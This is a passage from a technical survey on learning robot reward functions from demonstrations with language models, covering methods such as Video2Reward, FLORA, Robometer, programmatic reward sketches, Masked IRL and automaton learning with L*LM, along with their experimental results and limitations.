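Readable code can hide a bad guess as well as reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann write Alice's two possible motives as short algorithms. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half; the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The code makes her motive obvious only if variables such as `P_win` and `card_estimate` mean what their names suggest. Readers may place the same trust in a reward program's `goal_reached` variable, whatever it computes.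 GRACE has also produced misreadings.

The most important practical objection is that the recordings may be unable to correct the model. If the model writes *reach the red tile* and the demonstrator wanted cell 5, every walk in the original corridor fits the program perfectly, however many are recorded. One walk with the tile in cell 3 would expose the error, assuming the walker is roughly rational. A language model's expectations are therefore most useful for proposing goals, and recordings test those proposals best when they come from situations where the likely goals call for different actions.

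## Preparing the demonstrations and the behaviour to compare them with

A recording of someone opening a cabinet has to be converted into two forms before it can be used to test a proposed reward. One is a version short enough for the language model to read. The other is a set of variables that the reward program can compute both from the recording and while the robot trains. Each conversion discards information. If the prepared recording has no entry for the handle, the model is unlikely to write a reward that uses it, and no score computed from that recording will reveal the omission. A demonstration on its own rarely shows which of its features mattered, so it has to be compared with other behaviour that has been prepared in the same way.

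### Symbolic states, numbers and logs

A symbolic state describes a scene through short statements called predicates, such as `open(door)` or `on_top(cup, shelf)`. *Demo2Code* (Wang, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2023), an early system for turning demonstrations into programs, uses symbolic states. It outputs policy code, which tells the robot what to do, rather than a reward. Wang and colleagues regarded the reward as implicit in what the user wanted.

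Their recordings list only the predicates that change at each step. Even so, a long cooking task could overflow the prompt of GPT-3.5, the model they used, so it summarises in stages. It first condenses each demonstration into actions ("robot1 cooked patty6"), then into subtasks such as cooking and stacking, and stops when it judges that it can compress no further. It then merges the summaries into one task specification, uses this to write a main program, and fills in the missing functions until every function is built from the robot's existing library.

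In a simulated kitchen, 59% of the resulting programs met the user's goals and constraints in tests, compared with 29% of programs written from the instruction alone and 38% of those written from the demonstrations alone. Wang and colleagues also annotated seven videos of people washing dishes by hand. The system matched the person's habits in five of them, such as soaping everything before rinsing or finishing one dish at a time.

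Choosing predicates involves judging what matters in a demonstration, and predicates leave out force, speed and distance. `open(door)` is true whether the door was eased or wrenched open, so a reward built on it cannot penalise wrenching, and the fault appears only when the robot trains. Adding predicates does not reliably help. When Wang and colleagues added more to the dishwashing recordings, the number of matched habits fell from five to two. In the simulated kitchen, randomly removing 10% of the predicates did not worsen results overall and improved them on the longer tasks.

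Robots and simulators usually record numbers instead, such as joint angles, positions and velocities. These are precise, but an unlabelled array doesn't show that column 14 is the angle of the door. The recordings are also long, since 30 values recorded 50 times a second come to 15,000 numbers in ten seconds. Engineers can label the columns and keep fewer readings, but a grip that closes in a tenth of a second may then fall between two readings. A language model that reads the shortened table might reward a hand near the handle without requiring a grip. Scoring the model's program on the full recording might reveal this mistake.

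For tasks on a computer or phone, the recording is a log of screens, taps and keystrokes. GRACE's test tasks include operating phone apps. Such logs are exact and already close to text, but they omit what the user read and considered. Suppose a log shows someone tapping the second flight in a list. Unless the log also stores the other flights on the screen, we can't tell from it whether the user wanted the cheapest flight or the earliest, and a reward program may simply reward choosing the second item in the list.

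### From a video clip to reward code

Video keeps much more information, but a program that reads simulator variables cannot use it directly. In *Video2Reward*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reduce the video to a moving stick figure. They run a pose-estimation network on a clip of two or three seconds, long enough for two or three strides, to get the coordinates of each joint in each sampled frame. If the camera moves, they measure the coordinates relative to a box around the person or animal. This removes the camera's motion, but also most of the evidence of how far the body travelled.

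The coordinates go into the prompt as text, together with a task description, the simulator's source code and some coding rules. The search runs in rounds, as in Eureka. After each round, Zeng and colleagues compare the best robot with the video. They project its joint positions onto two dimensions, find the length of its stride, and cut its movement into pieces two strides long. They then use dynamic time warping (DTW) to measure how far each joint's path is from the one in the video. DTW can repeat points in either sequence to line the two up, so the sequences 0, 1, 2 and 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 have a distance of zero. The language model receives the distance for each joint and revises the program.

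They tested the method on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and on a simulated humanoid. Lower distances mean a closer match to the video:

| Source of the reward | ANYmal, ambling | ANYmal, running | Humanoid, running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 26.4 | 64.1 | 8.7 |
| Eureka | 34.2 | 94.5 | 8.2 |
| Eureka, told to move "like real" dogs or humans | 44.7 | 130.4 | 8.3 |
| Video2Reward | 17.3 | 28.1 | 7.4 |

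Giving the model coordinates helped, at least for the four-legged robot, but describing the gait in words did not. The comparison favours Video2Reward somewhat, since its search received these same distances as feedback. On the benchmark's own measure of task performance, where 1 matches the human-written reward, Video2Reward scored 1.00 on ANYmal and 1.18 on the humanoid, against 0.73 and 1.06 for Eureka. Without the video feedback, it scored 0.92 on ANYmal, so most of the gain there came from putting the coordinates in the first prompt.

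Zeng and colleagues pick the best candidate program in each round by the benchmark's measure rather than by the video. That measure rewards following a target velocity or moving fast in the right direction. DTW would be a poor replacement because it largely ignores tempo, so a robot making the right movements at half speed can score almost perfectly. The stick figure suits gaits because the movement itself is the goal, but a stick-figure recording of someone opening a cabinet would not show the cabinet.

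### Rewards from five real demonstrations

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents FLORA, a system that learns from five demonstrations without access to a simulator's variables. A person or a detection network marks the gripper, the object and the target once for each type of task. Vision networks then find these regions at the start of every new recording and track points on them in three dimensions. FLORA expresses the points relative to the objects, so their coordinates change little when the camera or the whole arrangement moves.

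GPT-4.1 divides the task into stages and labels each moment of the demonstrations. It then writes candidate programs that turn the tracked points into a progress value and a stage, and a numerical optimiser tunes the constants in each program, such as distance thresholds. Each candidate's score combines three measurements: how often its stage matches the label, how closely its progress value follows the passage of time, and how often a step earns a non-negative reward. The optimiser uses three of the demonstrations, and the other two help test whether a program generalises. GPT-4.1 then revises the best candidates using their scores and plots. The search takes between one and eight hours per task and requires no robot training.

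The reward is therefore partly code. The program is readable, but its inputs come from neural networks, and it serves only as the potential in potential-based shaping. Xu and colleagues add a bonus for each new milestone because, under ordinary shaping, a robot that drops the object at the last moment gets almost the same return as one that never picked it up. They prove that the best policies stay the same with the bonus included. FLORA's code describes how the task normally progresses, but it can't define the goal because it can't change the best policy. Someone must still supply a separate yes-or-no success signal, which in the real-robot experiments is a classifier.

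The code works well as guidance for training. On a real Franka arm, policies trained with it for 20 minutes succeeded in all 20 attempts at opening a box and all 20 at inserting a peg. The strongest baseline, a learned visual reward called ReWiND, had by then reached 8 of 20 on the box and 5 of 20 on the peg, though it caught up within 40 minutes. Unscrewing a light bulb was harder, and after an hour FLORA succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts and ReWiND in none. Xu and colleagues then reused the box-opening reward for two boxes of different colour, texture and size. After 30 minutes of new training, the robot opened one in 18 of 20 attempts and the other in 17, while with ReWiND it opened neither in any attempt.

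The five demonstrations need to cover varied starting positions. On a simulated lever-pulling task, recordings from an eighth of the range of starting positions produced a reward that still ranked trajectories well in familiar positions. In new positions, its rank correlation with the simulator's own reward was 0.17, compared with 0.92 when the recordings covered the full range. Making three of the five recordings noisy had almost no effect, but when all five were noisy, the correlation in new positions fell to 0.13. Because FLORA requires steady progress, it also penalises necessary backward movements, such as pulling a jammed peg partly out before pushing it in.

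### Choosing the comparison behaviour

A reward fitted only to successes can score well by measuring anything that increases during them. Xu and colleagues replaced FLORA's program with a neural network fitted to the same tracked points with the same objective. On new successes, the network's output correlated more strongly with time than the program's did (0.99 against 0.97). But on a mixture of successful, partly successful and random trajectories, the network's ranking agreed less with the simulator's (0.60, against 0.80 for the program). Code seems less prone to accidental fits, although its advantage shrank when objects were in new positions (0.57 for the program against 0.52 for the network).

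A contrast set protects against such fits more directly. It consists of trajectories assumed not to show the task done well, so a good reward should score them below the demonstrations. Suppose that in every recording of the cabinet, the person reaches for the handle, moves smoothly, shuts a drawer on the way and opens the door. A reward program could check for any one of these features.

| Trajectory | Reaches handle | Smooth | Drawer shut | Door open |
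|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Random movements | no | no | no | no |
| Noisy copy that slips off the handle | yes | no | yes | no |
| Other task: shutting the drawer | no | yes | yes | no |
| Learner's attempt: waiting at the handle | yes | yes | no | no |

All four programs look perfect when the demonstrations are compared with random movements, including one that rewards a shut drawer. The noisy copy rules out the handle and drawer programs but not the smoothness program, because the noise makes the movement jerky. Each of the last two rows also fails to rule out one wrong program, but any two of the last three rows together leave only the open-door program.

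Random behaviour is easy to generate, but it differs from a demonstration in almost every respect. Noisy copies of the demonstrations stay closer to the task, and PROF, a method for scoring reward code, uses them as its comparison trajectories. The learner's own attempts each require a training run, but they expose the weak points of the current reward, which is why classical IRL repeatedly uses them. As the learner improves, however, some of its attempts will open the door, and treating those as bad can lead the search to reject the correct program. Recordings of other tasks carry the same risk, since putting a cup in the cabinet involves opening its door.

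*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a visual reward model on successes paired with failed attempts at the same task and with videos of other tasks. It also creates artificial failures by playing part of a success backwards. It cuts every clip to eight frames so that the model can't use a video's length as a sign of its quality.

### Causal confusion

Imitation learning has the same problem with incidental features. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed that an imitator can perform worse when it has more information, both in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving. According to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), in the simpler environments de Haan and colleagues deliberately added to the state a variable that accompanied the expert's actions but did not cause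 them.

A common variable of this kind is the previous action. In a minute of driving with ten decisions a second, a driver might brake once, for three seconds. An imitator that repeats the driver's last action would be wrong only when the braking starts and when it stops, so it would predict 598 of the 600 decisions correctly. But if it drove the car itself, it would never begin to brake. Without the previous action among its inputs, it would have to use information about the road to predict when the driver brakes.

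De Haan and colleagues' remedy first separates the observations into distinct variables, then trains a policy that can work with any selection of them as the supposed causes of the expert's actions. Ten variables give 1,024 possible selections. The recordings are not enough to identify the right one, so the method intervenes, either by running the policy in the environment or asking the expert what to do in chosen states. Later work tries to avoid this interaction. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) improves cloning by discouraging the policy from relying on incidental features, without working out which features are causes.

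These experiments concern policies, but the same mistake in a reward can have worse results. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup always stands next to a bowl while a person teaches a robot to make coffee. An imitator that locates the cup by looking at the bowl still grasps the cup as long as the two stay together. A robot trained on a reward for approaching the bowl may go to the bowl instead, even when the cup is next to it. Code makes the mistake easier to find, because a reader can notice `bowl_position` in a program about making coffee. As with the red tile in the corridor, a recording with the cup and bowl apart would also expose it.

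### When success is visible only in images

A simulator or tracker can output the angle of a door, but it is hard to write a program that determines from coordinates whether a counter is clean or a towel is neatly folded. Code is the wrong form for at least the part of the reward that measures such goals, and the main alternative is a learned visual model.

Robometer takes a video and an instruction and estimates, for each frame, how far the task has progressed and whether it has succeeded. Liang and colleagues trained it on more than a million trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robot. In unfamiliar scenes, training on progress alone gave a rank correlation of 0.31 between the model's scores and the true order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts. Adding comparisons between trajectories raised the correlation to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. The model's accuracy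 in tracking progress within successful attempts barely changed, so this accuracy is a poor guide to whether a reward can detect failure.

On a real robot, training with Robometer's rewards raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. A competing model, RoboReward, reached 55%, partly because it often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object. Robometer cannot detect contact forces or grip firmness, and it may miss rare kinds of failure.

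Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, do without a contrast set. They object that a progress score can stay high after a mistake, for instance when a robot near the goal drops the object. Their model learns only from successes to predict how a network's internal representation of the image should change over the next half-second. It then compares the actual change with the prediction. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two changes and $m$ is the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger, the reward is

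$$r = m\cos\theta - 0.3\,(1 - m).$$

A step that matches the prediction scores 1, a step in the right direction but half the size scores 0.35, standing still scores about −0.3, and a full step in the opposite direction scores −1.

On 400 real-robot trajectories, Dream2Reward separated successes from failures about as well as Robometer, scoring 0.95 to Robometer's 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. In a separate set of robot recordings, it gave below-neutral rewards to 74.5% of the steps in poorly rated episodes, compared with 41.3% for Robometer. Policies trained with its rewards on four real tasks succeeded in 69 of 200 trials, compared with 56 for Robometer and 34 for plain imitation. Chance could explain the 13-trial gap between the two reward models. The formula also implies that a good but unusual way of doing the task will lose reward, because it differs from the predicted change.

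Neither model has a reward that a person can read, and both get the goal from a written instruction and a large general collection of videos. If one person's recordings show that they always use the handle, neither model will learn this without an instruction or further training. A program can instead call a visual model for the one condition that needs an image, such as whether the counter is clean, and keep the preference for the handle in code that the user can check.

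## Choosing what the language model writes and what the demonstrations fit

The small cabinet program measures the distance from gripper to handle and the angle of the door, adds a reward for each, and contains the numbers 0.05, 0.1, 60 and 1. Someone has to decide where each of these parts comes from. Language models are good at naming what a task involves and poor at choosing numbers. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024) gives an example from Yu and colleagues' system, in which the model set a four-legged robot's body height to 0.3 metres for a moonwalk. When asked why, the model answered that the value was arbitrary and should be adjusted to the robot. Demonstrations contain many exact numbers but don't show which quantities mattered to the demonstrator.

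The more of the reward a person or a language model specifies in advance, the fewer demonstrations are needed to determine the rest. But demonstrations can't correct a mistake in the specified part, so the choice depends on which source is more trustworthy for each part of the reward.

### Why a demonstration is not a worked example

Looking for a reward program is a case of program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. In programming by example, the specification is a list of inputs with their correct outputs. Someone who wants to shorten the names in a spreadsheet might enter "A. Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace", and the software searches for a program that turns the full name into the short one. It runs each candidate program and rejects any that produces a wrong output.

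A programmer can narrow the search by writing a sketch, a program with gaps called holes that the software fills. For the examples 1 → 5 and 2 → 8, the only solution to the sketch `h1 * x + h2` is `h1 = 3` and `h2 = 2`.

A demonstration gives a reward program its input, a sequence of states and actions, but not the rewards it should output. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li (2022) name this as a key difference from programming by example. They assume only that the demonstrations come from an expert whose behaviour is optimal under some way of filling the holes in the program.

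The cabinet program shows what this assumption gives us to work with. Replace its two rewards with holes, `near` for each step at the handle and `opened` for opening the door, which ends the episode. Suppose the recording shows someone opening the door as soon as they reach the handle, and that opening takes one step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, opening at once has a return of near + opened from that point, while waiting at the handle for ever has a return of 100 × near. The recorded choice is optimal only if

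$$\text{opened} \ge 99 \times \text{near}.$$

Any non-negative values for `near` and `opened` fit the recording, including 0.01 and 1, 1 and 1000, or two zeros.

To find this inequality, we had to think of waiting as an alternative to what the person did. In a larger task, finding the alternatives usually requires training a policy, as in classical IRL. Demonstrators also make mistakes, so one recording can't rule out a candidate program. Checking a candidate therefore usually takes a training run and a statistical comparison, whereas in programming by example it takes a fraction of a second. This is a strong reason to narrow the set of candidate programs before using the demonstrations.

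### Whether people's goals fit into programs

Shrinking the set helps only if it still contains a program for the person's goal, and some goals might not fit into any short program. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*. They asked people to invent scored single-player games in a simulated room, then wrote the games as programs in a language designed for the task. The language can combine and order conditions, for example requiring that a ball leave the player's hand and then land in a bin. Each program takes a record of someone's play and returns the score.

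The researchers also built a model that generates new games as programs. When these games came from parts of the program space that also contained human games, human evaluators could not tell them from games people made.

This is good evidence that programs can express goals people can state as rules. It is weaker evidence about everyday tasks, because the researchers asked for games with a score, so goals without clear rules were unlikely to appear. Someone who likes cabinet doors opened gently may never have put into words how fast is too fast. A program can still express that preference with a variable for the door's speed and a threshold that demonstrations might supply.

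### Filling the holes in a sketch

Zhou and Li's method dates from before language models took over the writing of rewards, so a person writes the sketch. Their first example is the Door-Key task from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent sees at most a 7 × 7 area in front of it and must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green goal tile. By default, the environment gives a reward only at the goal. A simplified version of their sketch might look like this, with the holes in capitals:

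```python
def reward(history):              # everything up to the current step
    event  = latest_event(history)
    locked = not door_unlocked(history)
    if event == "reach goal":              return GOAL
    if event == "unlock door":             return UNLOCK
    if event == "pick up key" and locked:  return PICK_UP
    if event == "drop key" and locked:     return DROP
    return 0
```

The program reads the whole history, so it can treat dropping the key differently before and after the door is opened. The person also writes constraints on the holes. Zhou and Li require that no event earns more than reaching the goal and that PICK_UP + DROP is at most zero. Without the second constraint, values of 0.5 and −0.3 would earn the agent 0.2 each time it picked up the key and dropped it again. If the goal is worth 1 and later rewards count in full, six rounds of this earn more than finishing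 the task. If the penalty for closing the door is too large, a poorly trained agent may learn to avoid the door altogether.

Constraints of this kind rule out bad values but do not identify good ones, which depend on the environment. Suppose an agent can try to finish a task directly, which works 5% of the time, or first aim for an intermediate event, which it reaches half the time. After that event it still finishes only 5% of the time, so the detour works in 2.5% of attempts. An expert's demonstrations would show the direct route, but an engineer who rewards the intermediate event as progress will keep the agent on the detour for much of its training.

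#### The search over programs

The method looks for hole values under which behaviour that earns high reward resembles the demonstrations. As in Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy model, a program $l$ weights each trajectory's probability by $\exp l(\tau)$, where $l(\tau)$ is the total reward the program gives the trajectory $\tau$. Zhou and Li also multiply by a factor for the environment's randomness. Because the sketch allows only certain rewards, there may be no hole values that make the resulting distribution equal the demonstrator's, so Zhou and Li look for the closest match.

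They judge closeness with a classifier, as GAIL does. A neural network $f$ gives its own reward to each step, and the estimated probability that step $t$ came from the demonstrator is

$$D_t = \frac{\exp f(s_t, a_t)}{\exp f(s_t, a_t) + \exp l_t},$$

where $l_t$ is the program's reward for the step. If $f$ gives 1 and the program gives 0, $D_t$ is 0.73. If the two agree, it is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Training adjusts $f$ to make the classifier right more often and adjusts the program to make it wrong more often.

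Neural networks improve by following derivatives, but a program full of `if` statements may not have useful ones. Zhou and Li therefore train a sampler, a normal distribution over the hole values whose mean and variance come from a small network. Each round goes as follows. The current policy produces a batch of trajectories. The program at the mean of the distribution scores them, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm uses these scores to improve the policy. The sampler then draws $K$ programs, each of which scores the same batch, and the method updates $f$ and the sampler. If $J(l)$ measures how well program $l$ misleads the classifier, the sampler's parameters $\varphi$ move in the direction

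$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(l_k)\, \nabla_\varphi \log q_\varphi(l_k),$$

where $q_\varphi(l_k)$ is the probability density of drawing program $l_k$. The derivative is of the sampler and never of the program. If the sampler draws 0.1 and 0.5 for UNLOCK and the higher value misleads the classifier more, the mean moves towards 0.5.

The trajectories come from a policy trained on one program but are used to evaluate $K$ programs. Zhou and Li correct for this by weighting each trajectory in proportion to $\exp l(\tau)/\pi(\tau)$, where $l(\tau)$ is the total reward the candidate program gives it and $\pi(\tau)$ is its probability under the policy. If the policy is equally likely to produce two trajectories and a candidate gives them total rewards of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. One policy can therefore be used to evaluate many programs, whereas Eureka trains a separate policy for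 every candidate. The correction becomes unreliable when a candidate rewards behaviour that the current policy almost never produces.

The prior allows only programs that satisfy the constraints. But a normal distribution always leaves some probability on forbidden values, so in practice the method adds a penalty when the program at the mean breaks a constraint. The penalty makes violations less likely but does not rule them out, so anyone using the final program should check it against the constraints.

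#### What one demonstration was enough for

Zhou and Li tested their method on three MiniGrid tasks with ten demonstrations each. On an 8 × 8 Door-Key grid, it needed fewer steps of experience than the same learning algorithms did with the default reward, while GAIL and another adversarial IRL method stayed near zero. The policies reached an average return of 0.8 just as quickly with one demonstration as with ten. The same was true in KeyCorridor, where the agent searches several rooms for a key to the room that holds a ball. In ObstructedMaze, where balls block locked doors and boxes hide the keys, six demonstrations worked about as well as ten, but performance dropped sharply with fewer than six.

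The learned programs also worked in larger environments. The program learned on the small Door-Key grid trained agents on a 16 × 16 grid faster than the default reward did, and the program learned in a two-room maze did the same in a maze with up to nine rooms. A program written in terms of events has an advantage here because an event such as unlocking a door means the same thing in any maze.

A single demonstration could suffice because the sketch already listed the subtasks and left only a few numbers open. None of the baselines received this information, so the experiments show the combined value of the sketch and the demonstrations. A comparison with sensible hand-picked numbers in the same sketch would show how much the demonstrations contributed, which may be little for Door-Key. The sketch also limits what can be learned from the demonstrations. If the demonstrator had deliberately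 avoided some tile and the sketch had no event for it, no choice of numbers would have made the reward reflect that.

### When the language model writes the sketch

Zhou and Li proposed reducing the human work of writing sketches, much of which language models can now do. In FLORA, GPT-4.1 writes programs over tracked points, and an optimiser tunes their constants on the demonstrations. Zeng, Mu and Shao also have a language model write the form of the reward, but set the numbers without human demonstrations.

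GPT-4 describes the task, breaks it into steps with lists of dos and don'ts, and writes a reward function that takes all its numbers as arguments. A policy trains on this reward. The system then takes five trajectories from the latest policy and, where the learning algorithm keeps a store of past behaviour, five more from across the range of rewards found there. GPT-4 reads the final feature values of each trajectory and ranks them, and the system compares this ranking with the one the reward function produces. It collects the pairs on which the two disagree and an equal number on which they agree, then searches for parameters $\theta$ that make GPT-4's preferences more probable under

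$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp \beta R_\theta(\tau_i)}{\exp \beta R_\theta(\tau_i) + \exp \beta R_\theta(\tau_j)},$$

where $\succ$ means "is better than" and $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward. With their setting of $\beta = 0.9$, a trajectory that earns 2 more than another should win the comparison 86% of the time. If the rankings agree and the policy still fails, GPT-4 suggests which parameter to raise or lower, and the search chooses the amount.

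In the cabinet task, a large reward for reaching the handle and a small one for pulling led the policy to keep touching the handle, because a clumsy pull might break contact. GPT-4 preferred trajectories in which the door or drawer had moved further, so the updates raised the reward for pulling, which corrected this familiar fault. On a chair-pushing task, tuning raised the success rate from 61% to 84%, while the expert-written reward peaked at 35%.

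The method also opened a pair of scissors with two robot hands in 95% of attempts, compared with 0.2% for Eureka, and used about a tenth as many tokens. The comparison put Eureka at a disadvantage because its candidates trained for only five passes before receiving a score, although Zeng, Mu and Shao observed that visible progress often took hundreds or thousands. Their method also checks the simulator's success rate when deciding whether to stop or adjust a parameter.

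GPT-4 is shown only the final state, so it can't judge a task such as walking along an S-shaped path. A more important limit is that GPT-4 supplies both the reward function's form and the rankings. If it is wrong about what a particular person wants, both will contain the same error, and their agreement will look like success. Ranking a few human demonstrations above the policy's attempts would add outside evidence with little extra work.

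### Telling the learner what to ignore

A language model can help recover a reward function without writing any part of it. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses one to identify which parts of the state are relevant, and uses IRL to learn a neural reward from the demonstrations.

The robot arm hands over a mug of coffee near a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers, 12 for the gripper's position and rotation and the other seven for the positions of the person, laptop and table. A demonstration that curves around the laptop could mean that the user wants to protect the laptop, wants the mug to pass close to the person, or likes curved movements. With few demonstrations, a neural network may learn any of these preferences.

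Each demonstration comes with an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". Given the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers, GPT-4o returns a mask $m$, in which $m^{(j)}$ is 1 if component $j$ matters and 0 otherwise. For this instruction, a correct mask selects only the positions of the gripper and the laptop. The mask doesn't specify how close is too close, so that has to be learned from the demonstrations.

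The simplest use of the mask would set the irrelevant components to zero before the network reads them. The trouble is that one wrong zero in the mask would hide the laptop from the reward completely. Hwang and colleagues instead penalise the reward $r_\theta(s \mid \ell)$, which depends on the state and the instruction $\ell$, for reacting to changes in components that should not matter:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E} \sum_{s \in \tau} \sum_{j} \big(1 - m^{(j)}\big)\, \Big| r_\theta\big(s^{(j)} \mid \ell\big) - r_\theta(s \mid \ell) \Big|.$$

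Here $s^{(j)}$ is the state after adding a random number between 0 and 1 to component $j$ alone. Training minimises the ordinary maximum-entropy IRL loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty, with $\lambda$ set to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

If the reward is a weighted sum of the components, adding $\varepsilon$ to component $j$ changes the reward by $|w_j|\,\varepsilon$, where $w_j$ is the component's weight. Since $\varepsilon$ averages one half, the penalty for each state is half the sum of the absolute weights on the irrelevant components. This is a lasso penalty, which pushes weights towards zero but lets one stay large if the data support it strongly enough, so good demonstrations can override a mistaken mask.

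#### Fewer demonstrations per preference

In simulation, Hwang and colleagues defined preferences over five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. Each feature could be wanted, unwanted or irrelevant, which gives $3^5 - 1 = 242$ preferences, excluding the case where all five are irrelevant. They trained one reward model on 40 of these and fine-tuned it on 30 others. They then tested whether the model picked the one of two new trajectories that better matched the true preference.

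The baseline was a reward model that takes the instruction as input but has no mask. Masked IRL outperformed it by up to 15%, and the baseline needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. Setting components to zero worked with perfect masks but performed poorly with GPT-4o's imperfect ones, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. The penalty still worked with GPT-4o's masks.

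These tests used existing trajectories. Even in the real-robot experiments, the learned reward was used only to pick the best of a fixed set, and no policy was trained on it. Two experts guided the arm through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences, and the trajectories picked using Masked IRL fell short of the best available by 45% less than the baseline's did, or 59% less with perfect masks. But training pushes a policy toward whatever earns the most reward, including behaviour unlike any recording, and the experiments do not show how well the learned reward would work in that case.

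#### Instructions that leave something out

People often give incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away" or "Table". Hwang and colleagues give GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and ask it to explain how the two paths differ. Each path is given as a list of numerical values at 21 time steps. If the demonstration keeps further from the table than the shortest path does, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the table". The shortest path is a contrast set with one member, and it is a good choice because it shows what the arm would have done with no preference.

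They tried this on six simple preferences, each about one object. The clarified instructions included the right one 76.4% of the time. The quality of the masks also improved:

| Instruction | Marked components that mattered | Components that mattered and were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Clarifying an instruction left many fewer needless components in the mask, but the mask also missed slightly more of the necessary ones. With clear instructions, GPT-4o's only mistake was marking too many components. This is the safer error because the network can still learn from the demonstrations to ignore a component. The masks may have been less complete for preferences about several features at once, which would explain why zeroing out components did so badly there.

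Masked IRL with clarified instructions achieved a win rate on new preferences 21.4% higher than the baseline with ambiguous instructions. This figure is probably optimistic, because GPT-5 clarified the instructions in five separate rounds and the researchers trained on the most accurate round. A user who does not know the right answers could not tell which round that was.

In this comparison, every departure from the shortest path also counts as a sign of preference. If a demonstrator takes a wide path out of habit, like the person in the GRAIL example who always walks through the park, GPT-5 would name whichever object that path happened to avoid. The prompts also contain some advice specific to this scene, such as to measure distance from a person horizontally, and someone would have to write new advice for each new setting.

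The resulting reward function is a neural network, so the mask is the only part a person can read. They can still easily spot some errors in the mask before training begins, such as selecting the laptop for an instruction about the table.

### Asking which sequences count as success

All the rewards in Masked IRL depend on the current state, but some goals depend on what happened earlier. For example, a robot that may recharge only when dry must treat the charging tile differently after crossing water, although the tile looks the same. In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2025) learn these goals as deterministic finite automata. An automaton reads a sequence of events one at a time, tracks which of a few internal states it is in, and accepts the sequence if it ends in an approved state.

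The robot moves on a grid with red tiles for lava, blue for water, green for drying and yellow for recharging. It must avoid lava, eventually recharge and, if it gets wet, dry off before recharging. If the walk ends at the first recharge, the following automaton encodes these rules. It starts in the state "dry" and accepts a walk that ends in "recharged".

| Current state | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
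|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | failed | wet | dry | recharged |
| Wet | failed | wet | dry | failed |

The sequence blue, green, yellow leads from dry to wet, back to dry and then to recharged, so the automaton accepts it. The sequence blue, yellow ends in failure. An automaton becomes a reward program if we give a reward of 1 for entering an accepting state, and Zhou and Li show how to write one as a sketch with a variable for the current state. An automaton has an advantage over general code because standard methods can verify its properties and combine it with other automata, such as one that forbids speeding when children are present.

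#### Short questions instead of a whole program

The language model answers questions of the form "is blue, yellow a good sequence?" It writes out its reasoning and then answers yes, no or unsure, the only answers the software allows. To choose a question, the learner uses a constraint solver to find two of the smallest automata that fit all the answers so far, then asks about a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects. Suppose yellow is known to be good and red, yellow is known to be bad. This fits both an automaton that only forbids lava and one that also requires drying off, and asking about blue, yellow distinguishes them. When the questions run out, the learner returns the smallest automaton that fits. L\*LM is named after L\*, a classic 1987 algorithm that also learns automata by asking a teacher. The researchers tried L\* as an alternative way of choosing questions.

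The language model can answer "unsure" because the description of the task may not cover the question. Without that option, it would often write in its reasoning that it was unsure and then give a definite answer anyway. The solver-based learner ignores unsure answers and moves on to another question.

#### What the demonstrations add

Demonstrations can't simply join the list of good sequences, because wind occasionally pushes the robot off course and even an expert may end up breaking a rule. L\*LM handles them with an earlier algorithm, Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS). It gives each automaton $D$ an energy, given the demonstrations $\xi$:

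$$U(D, \xi) = -\log \Pr(\xi \mid D) + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(D).$$

The first term measures how surprising the demonstrations would be if the robot were pursuing $D$, using a planner based on the maximum causal entropy model. The second penalises complexity. Suppose a two-state automaton that requires only yellow gives the demonstrations a probability of 0.001, while the four-state one in the table gives them 0.05. With $\lambda = 1$ and size counted in states, their energies are 8.9 and 7.0, so the four-state automaton is preferred because its energy is lower. With $\lambda = 3$, the energies are 12.9 and 15.0, and the two-state automaton is preferred. The right value of $\lambda$ depends on how complicated one expects the goal to be, which cannot be determined from the demonstrations.

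DISS also produces new examples for the learner. If the current automaton requires only that the robot reach yellow, the robot's detour around the lava is surprising, because a shorter path led through it. Labelling the sequence "red, yellow" as bad explains the detour. The learner receives this label, queries the language model again and proposes a new automaton. After a fixed number of rounds, DISS returns the automaton with the lowest energy.

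In the main experiment, the learner had two demonstrations. In one, the wind pushes the robot off its path, and the robot then visits a drying tile before recharging. This accident reveals the rule about drying off because it put the demonstrator in a situation they would have avoided. The language model was Mixtral-8x7B, and in some runs the researchers left the drying rule out of the task description they gave it.

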